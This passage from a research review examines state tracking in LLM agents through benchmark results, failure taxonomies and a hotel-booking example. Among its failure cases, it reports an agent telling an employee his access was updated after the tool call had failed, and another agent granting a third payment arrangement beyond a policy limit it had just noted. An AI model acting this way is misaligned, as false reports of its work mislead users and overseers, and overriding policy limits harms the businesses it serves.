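However, the comparison favours people. The human score on each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so five successes in 20 are enough for a full score on a pass-or-fail problem, whereas the models had one attempt each. The models are more than a year old, and the results reflect how well they learned unfamiliar rules more than how well they tracked a state under rules they already knew.

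### Right about the facts, wrong about the action

Questions about the next action avoid the objection about irrelevant rooms. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman took 19,663 moments from agent tasks, including household simulations, text games and τ²-bench's customer service. At each moment, they asked a model to choose the next action from a list. They also asked it about facts such as whether the last action had worked, what the agent was carrying and whether the rules allowed an action. The prompt for each question left out the model's answers to the others.

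They tested 17 fast systems that choose an option without writing anything, along with GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. The table shows five of the 18:

| System | All facts right | Action right | Wrong actions with all facts right | Wrong when all facts right | Wrong when a fact was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.3% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 10.5% | 29.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.8% | 81.1% | 80.9% | 17.2% | 32.2% |
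| Eikos-27B | 85.0% | 79.5% | 77.7% | 18.7% | 30.5% |
| JEV | 83.3% | 76.3% | 73.1% | 20.8% | 38.1% |
| Kev-9B | 60.0% | 62.6% | 49.2% | 30.7% | 47.5% |

For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions came when the system had answered every factual question correctly. These systems nearly always had the facts right, so most of their errors would fall in this group even if having the facts right helped them choose actions. The last two columns better show whether it helped. GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong action almost three times as often when it had a fact wrong as when it had them all right. Even with a fact wrong, it chose a right action about 70% of the time, so a right action is weak evidence that a model has tracked the state correctly.

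Some of the apparent errors were also good moves. In the simulations, Li, Krishnan and Padman worked out the shortest way to finish from each position and found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" actions were as good as the approved ones. The share was higher for GPT-6.1 Sol, up to 96% in the text games.

Removing the history of earlier actions and observations tests whether a score depends on the past. Without that history, JEV's accuracy fell from 87.2% to 13.7% on household tasks that required remembering an earlier observation. In BabyAI, a simulation in which the current view usually shows what to do next, JEV's accuracy fell only from 73.3% to 70.1%, and Gemma-4-31B's rose. A good BabyAI score is therefore little evidence of whether a model can track state.

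Another test is to give the model the state and see how much its score improves. Yi, Zhu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), using stories that test whether a model understands what characters believe. When a program tracked the state and passed it to GPT-4o, the model came close to human performance. Much of the difficulty seems to have been in tracking the story rather than in reasoning about beliefs.

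The same method gave mixed results when models had to choose actions. Li, Krishnan and Padman generated 1,200 cases in which four ordered rules and four facts determined which of nine actions was right. JEV chose correctly in 79.1% of cases when given the history and in all of them when given only the facts. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts to the history raised its score to 96.8%, so it could extract the facts but had failed to combine them. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, scored 92.8% from the history, and most of its errors involved a misread fact.

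On ordinary benchmark cases, adding the correct facts helped most systems by only 2.9 to 7.1 percentage points. This doesn't prove that they already knew everything they needed, because the questions may have missed something. Li, Krishnan and Padman give a condition for ruling that out. Let S be a group of states in which the correct answers to all the factual questions are the same, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in state s. The answers are enough to choose an action only if

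⋂_{s∈S} G(s) ≠ ∅

which means that at least one action is right in every state in the group. The generated cases meet this condition, but the ordinary ones often don't. On household tasks, facts chosen for their relevance to the decision raised JEV's accuracy by 5.3 points, while naming the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. It seems to have been short of a plan more than of facts.

The customer-service cases are the clearest example of models reporting the state correctly but not acting on it. Li, Krishnan and Padman changed one field in a record so that the policy required a different tool call. Four systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, but they switched to a different call in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. On 300 coding cases, by contrast, JEV chose the right action every time but answered only 85.2% of the factual questions correctly.

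These were single decisions with the options supplied. In a full run, an agent's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later, and it may be able to look up a fact it has forgotten.

### No study connects a mechanism to an agent's score

The most direct evidence would come from finding a tracking mechanism inside a model, changing it, and measuring the effect on that model's score as an agent. Two searches of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no study that does this, for parity or any similar mechanism.

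Several studies cover part of the link between state-tracking shortcuts and agent scores. Tang and colleagues traced wrong answers about boxes to the removal tag, work they describe as new for models larger than toy networks, but they didn't test the models as agents. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations that affects whether an agent calls a tool, including with other tools and kinds of request, but this mechanism controls the decision to act rather than knowledge of the state.

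*UltraCUA* (2025) compares computer-use agents trained with and without written notes about the state, and describes the gains from the notes as modest. This shows that notes can help, but not what the model does without them. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes controlled tests of whether an agent retains the state during a workflow, but its experiments mainly use programmed controllers, so they can't establish how language models would perform.

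The removal tag suggests a way to connect the box-story results to agent scores. Suppose a customer has travel insurance on two bookings and cancels it on one. If the tag works in an agent as it did in the box stories, the agent may later act as though neither booking has insurance. A researcher could run an open model on many such requests, once with the tag erased and once with an unrelated edit of the same size, and compare the scores. The requests would also need a version in which the agent can look up the second booking before it acts. If the errors occurred only when the agent couldn't look up the booking, the mechanism would be real but wouldn't affect the score of an agent that checks.

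## When shortcuts fail in long tool-using tasks

An agent can complete a long task by following a simple rule if the rule happens to give the right values. A single small change to the task may make the rule fail, but an agent that checks the record before acting can still avoid the error.

### A booking that the last value gets right

Ana Ruiz has booked a standard room from 7 to 9 October. She asks the hotel's agent for a deluxe room, changes her mind and asks for a suite, then adds a night. The agent makes ten tool calls:

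1. find the booking
2. look up Ana's customer profile
3. search the hotel's policy on changes
4. check that a deluxe room is free
5. change the room to deluxe
6. check that a suite is free
7. change the room to a suite
8. change the check-out date to 10 October
9. open a support ticket
10. write the final room and dates in the ticket, then close it

This example is invented, but it is about as long as a typical run in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Most of the models tested averaged 9 to 12 tool calls per run. The tasks also often end like the example. In one successful run, GPT-5.4 added a request for a quiet room to a booking and recorded the outcome in a support ticket.

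Suppose the agent fills in the ticket with the last value mentioned for each field. The last room mentioned is a suite and the last check-out date is 10 October, so the ticket is right. The agent would pass a check of the whole database without working out how the changes combine.

Suppose call 7 returns an error because someone else has just taken the suite. The booking still has the deluxe room from call 5, but the last room mentioned is the suite, so an agent following the rule puts the wrong room in the ticket. An agent that rereads the booking before call 10 gets the ticket right in both versions without tracking anything.

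### Seven conditions and the evidence for each

A failed tool call is one of seven conditions under which a shortcut can go wrong. The table shows how each could arise in a hotel booking and whether the evidence for it comes from agents or from simpler tasks.

| Condition | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More updates than in training | A tour group's head count changes 200 times | Inferred from simpler tasks |
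| Order matters | Ana swaps rooms with Ben, who then swaps with Carla | Inferred from simpler tasks |
| Cancelled, then restored | Ana asks for the room she had before the suite | Inferred from simpler tasks |
| Two records with the same name | Ana has two bookings and cancels one | Inferred from simpler tasks |
| Failed call | The change to a suite returns an error | Agents |
| Change by someone else | The front desk moves Ana after call 8 | A survey's judgement, no measurements |
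| Shortened history | The software deletes the results of early calls | Agents, mostly in single decisions |

Shortcuts can fail when a task has more updates than the tasks in training. The direct evidence for this comes from small trained networks. We rarely know how long the tasks in a large language model's training were, so tests of these models mostly show only what happens as a task gets longer.

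Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. At every turn it receives a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tested on it were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs.

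If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects an error, the length at which it has a 50% chance of a perfect run is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

With p = 0.99, H is about 69 steps, and with p = 0.999 it is about 693. A small improvement per step therefore greatly increases how long a task a model can complete. But in the experiment, accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, so p was not constant.

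To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues edited the models' earlier answers. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they put more errors into the history. Larger models were no less affected by these errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not affected. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn, and Claude 4 Sonnet could carry out 432.

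Agents are also more likely to make an error right after another error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps were wrong after a correct step, and 40.4% were wrong after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This fits the effect Sinha and colleagues found, but it could also arise because some tasks are harder than others or because one bad command breaks something that later commands need.

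Ana's room swaps have the same structure as the shuffled cups, in that changing the order of the swaps can change the result. Sinha and colleagues' task was adding to a running total, where order doesn't affect the result, so their findings don't show how well models handle tasks where order matters.

Order can matter with only two tool calls. In one Thinkingbox task, an employee with read-only access to a program needs permission to make changes. The agent has to revoke the old access and then grant the new one. If it tries to grant the new access first, the call fails because the employee already has access, and revoking the old access afterwards would leave the employee with none. An agent failed this task, but it never revoked anything, so its failure isn't evidence of a shortcut that ignores order.

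**Restoring an earlier value.** The last-value rule fails on Ana's request for "the room I had before the suite" because the last room named is the suite. Rereading the booking may not help either. In the quiet-room run, the booking record listed past changes, but its entry showed only that the special requests had been updated, not what they were before. If room changes are logged the same way, the agent has to find the deluxe room in its own history. The evidence that models get this wrong comes from the box stories, in which CodeLlama-13B often left out an object that had been removed and put back.

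If an agent marked cancellations by customer name only, it might treat both of Ana's bookings as cancelled, much as the removal tag in the box stories suppressed an object in every box. Business software makes this less likely by giving each booking a reference number, but an agent still has to use the right identifier. In another Thinkingbox run, an agent searched for a customer's support tickets by email address and found none, because the tickets were filed under a numeric user ID. It searched again with the ID and found the right ticket.

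**A failed call** is the best-documented condition under which agents' shortcuts fail. In the access task, the agent tried to grant the new permission and got an error that the employee already had access to the program. It then told him it had updated his access. The database still showed read-only access, and the support ticket the policy required didn't exist.

**An agent can't track a change that someone else makes without its knowledge.** If the front desk moves Ana to another room after call 8, an agent that has correctly tracked every update it saw will still write the wrong room in the ticket. In their survey *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) call keeping state consistent during parallel work a core bottleneck, but they don't measure how often agents fail this way. Thinkingbox can't measure it either, because only the agent can use the tools that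 change its databases.

If the software around the agent deletes the results of early tool calls, the agent may lose the only mention of a value. Removing the history sharply reduced JEV's accuracy on household tasks that depended on an earlier observation, but this was tested on single decisions rather than full runs.

Shortening the history can also help. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) builds on the observation that models reason more reliably over short text, and replaces the earlier text with a summary after each stretch of reasoning. For Ana's booking, a summary that reads "deluxe room, suite request failed" would be safer than the full history, but an incorrect summary such as "changed to suite" would be worse.

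### Checking again, keeping notes and running code

Few experiments separately test aids such as repeated checks, notes and code. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) did so with a 400-step ledger and Qwen3-8B, a small model run without reasoning or tools.

At each step, the model received a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had processed, copy the code and add the numbers. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the sum. The model's answers stayed in the text, so the running count served as a written note of the state.

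In 20 runs, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, but it only had to add one to the last number it had written. Serval then inserted irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The model's sums were affected far less, if at all.

The most useful result for agents is that a model can recover from a wrong count when later messages state the true one. Serval raised the count in one of the model's answers by ten and let the run continue. Without reminders, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to the right number in all 20, usually at the next step. When irrelevant text preceded every record, the same kind of reminder reduced the number of runs with a counting error from 15 in 20 to none.

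An agent's own ledger can therefore preserve mistakes as well as correct values. The reminders worked because they came from a program that had the right answer. Rereading the booking similarly gives the agent the correct value for Ana's room, if the tool returns the current record. But it's unclear whether a single check would be enough in the ledger task, since Serval repeated the reminder at every step.

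Extra information can also hurt performance. When Serval listed the codes that had already appeared, the model made fewer mistakes about duplicates, but it got the count wrong in all 20 runs. An agent that reads the entire customer file before every action might have the same problem, but I wouldn't assume so based on one small model in a highly repetitive task.

Serval also describes a 2026 experiment by Pai and Xian with 196 dependent tool calls, in which the model lost track of which round it was on. The round number was implicit, whereas Serval's model wrote down its count at every step. The two tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

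Code can track the state instead of the model, as it did in Lee's test of room swaps. If a program stores the room type and changes it only when a tool reports success, the model doesn't have to remember the room type, but it still has to give the program the right updates.

Tests of newer models suggest that the surrounding software still matters. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which each event has to follow physically from the one before. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands. Claude Fable 5.1's score also fell more gradually with similar software than without it. These programs provide several aids at once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of running code from that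 of keeping notes or seeing error messages. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, likewise reports that a model's reliability is hard to separate from that of the software around it.

Rahman and colleagues found that software-engineering agents failed to notice their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved 72% of the tasks. Computer-use agents usually noticed theirs but solved only 19%. Feedback from the environment may explain the difference. Rahman and colleagues attribute it to failing tests and error reports, which alert a software agent to mistakes it missed in its own reasoning. They present this finding as tentative, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

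### What goes wrong in real runs

Li, Ko and colleagues gave each of 18 models 20 attempts at every Thinkingbox task. Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate, 66.5%. The researchers sorted failed runs into four groups. Averaged over 14 models, they classified 79.9% of failures as "tool usage", 10.3% as wrong state updates, 7.0% as incomplete replies to the user, and 2.9% as runs that made no required change.

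"Tool usage" sounds like badly written commands, but the group is much broader. It covers any run in which a tool reports an error, a requirement isn't met or a search finds nothing, and the agent doesn't recover. The shares also vary by type of business:

| Business | Tool usage | Wrong state update | Other two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.8% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Travel | 84.0% | 3.5% | 12.4% |
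| Car insurance | 51.3% | 29.9% | 18.9% |
| Bank IT support | 81.7% | 5.5% | 12.7% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 75.2% | 10.5% | 14.1% |

Each failed run goes into only one group, and tool usage is checked first. If Ana's suite request fails and the agent writes "suite" in the ticket, the run counts as tool usage even though the ticket is wrong. The 10.3% therefore covers only the wrong updates left over after the other three checks. In a separate analysis of 79,853 failed runs, 77.6% had at least one field with the wrong value.

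Neither percentage measures how often agents lose track of the state. A field can be wrong because the agent misunderstood a policy, and an agent that knows the correct state can still make a wrong update. In one insurance task, a customer wanted more time to pay. The agent found that she had already had two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum allowed, and wrote this in the support ticket, but then granted her a third.

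An agent that relies on a fixed rule should tend to fail the same tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.4 failed 45 of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts, and those tasks account for about 26% of its failures. GPT-6 Astra failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, and those account for about 70% of its failures. Most of GPT-5.4's failures were therefore on tasks it sometimes completed, which is hard to explain with a rule that always gives the wrong answer. Astra's failures fit a fixed rule better, but consistently misreading a policy would produce the same pattern.

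### Where a lost state would be counted

Rahman and colleagues classified mistakes more finely. Human annotators identified the wrong steps in agent runs, and a language model sorted 6,967 of these mistakes, all from software engineering and computer use, into 88 categories. Part of the annotated data forms a benchmark called Traverse. The memory and context family accounts for 86 mistakes, or 1.2%. A separate category for missing a change of state, which includes wrongly believing that something succeeded, has no cases.

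That zero is hard to trust because the classifier had to choose one category for each mistake, and several others overlap with this one. If an agent told Ana she had a suite after the call failed, the classifier could label the mistake "ignored error message", "hallucinated state" or "false assumption". If the agent confused her two bookings, the label could be "confused entities" or "wrong target". Two language models that classified the same mistakes agreed reasonably well on the broad family (a kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on the exact category (0.30). Rahman and colleagues therefore don't draw conclusions from single categories.

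The definition of a mistake also excludes some cases, because a step counted as wrong only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. If the front desk moved Ana to another room without the agent's knowledge, writing down her old room might not count as a mistake.

Another possible objection is that one lost fact could cause a long series of bad commands, which would make memory look less important than it is. This can be checked because the classification separates new mistakes from the consequences of earlier ones. The last column below is calculated from the paper's figures.

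| Family | Share of all mistakes | Share of new mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% |
| Planning and strategy | 24.0% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 11% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 2% |
| Memory and context | 1.2% | 2% |
| Other four families | 10.5% | 9% |

Memory's share rises only to about 2%. Tracking errors could also be classified under reasoning, tools and perception, but even if every new mistake in those three families were a tracking error, they and memory together would make up about 31% of the total. The real share must be well below that, because these families also include wrong guesses about the cause of a bug, missing installations and misused commands. Some action mistakes, such as commands aimed at the wrong file, may also be tracking errors, but that family includes many syntax errors and wrong options too.

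Both studies therefore suggest that state tracking isn't the main cause of agent failure. The most common mistake in the Traverse analysis was choosing an approach that couldn't solve the task. In the largest group of failures in Thinkingbox, the agent didn't recover from a tool error, a missing requirement or an empty search. The tool's latest output often shows what went wrong, so the agent doesn't need to combine a long series of updates to find out. Length is also unlikely to explain most failures in runs of about ten calls, since GPT-5 could keep a running total for more than 2,100 steps. Booking steps are harder than additions, but mostly because they involve policies, searches and decisions.

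This evidence is weaker for long chains of dependent changes, which may be rare in both datasets. The classified Traverse mistakes come from programming and terminal work, where an agent can usually reopen a file to see its current contents. To count tracking errors directly, a team could record which room the agent believes Ana has after every call and compare it with the database, regardless of any other errors in the run.

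Serval's ledger shows why each error needs its own label. The original scoring gave each line a single label and checked the count before the code and the sum, so any line with a wrong count got the label "counter", even if the sum was wrong too. After an outside review, Serval rescored every part of each line separately.
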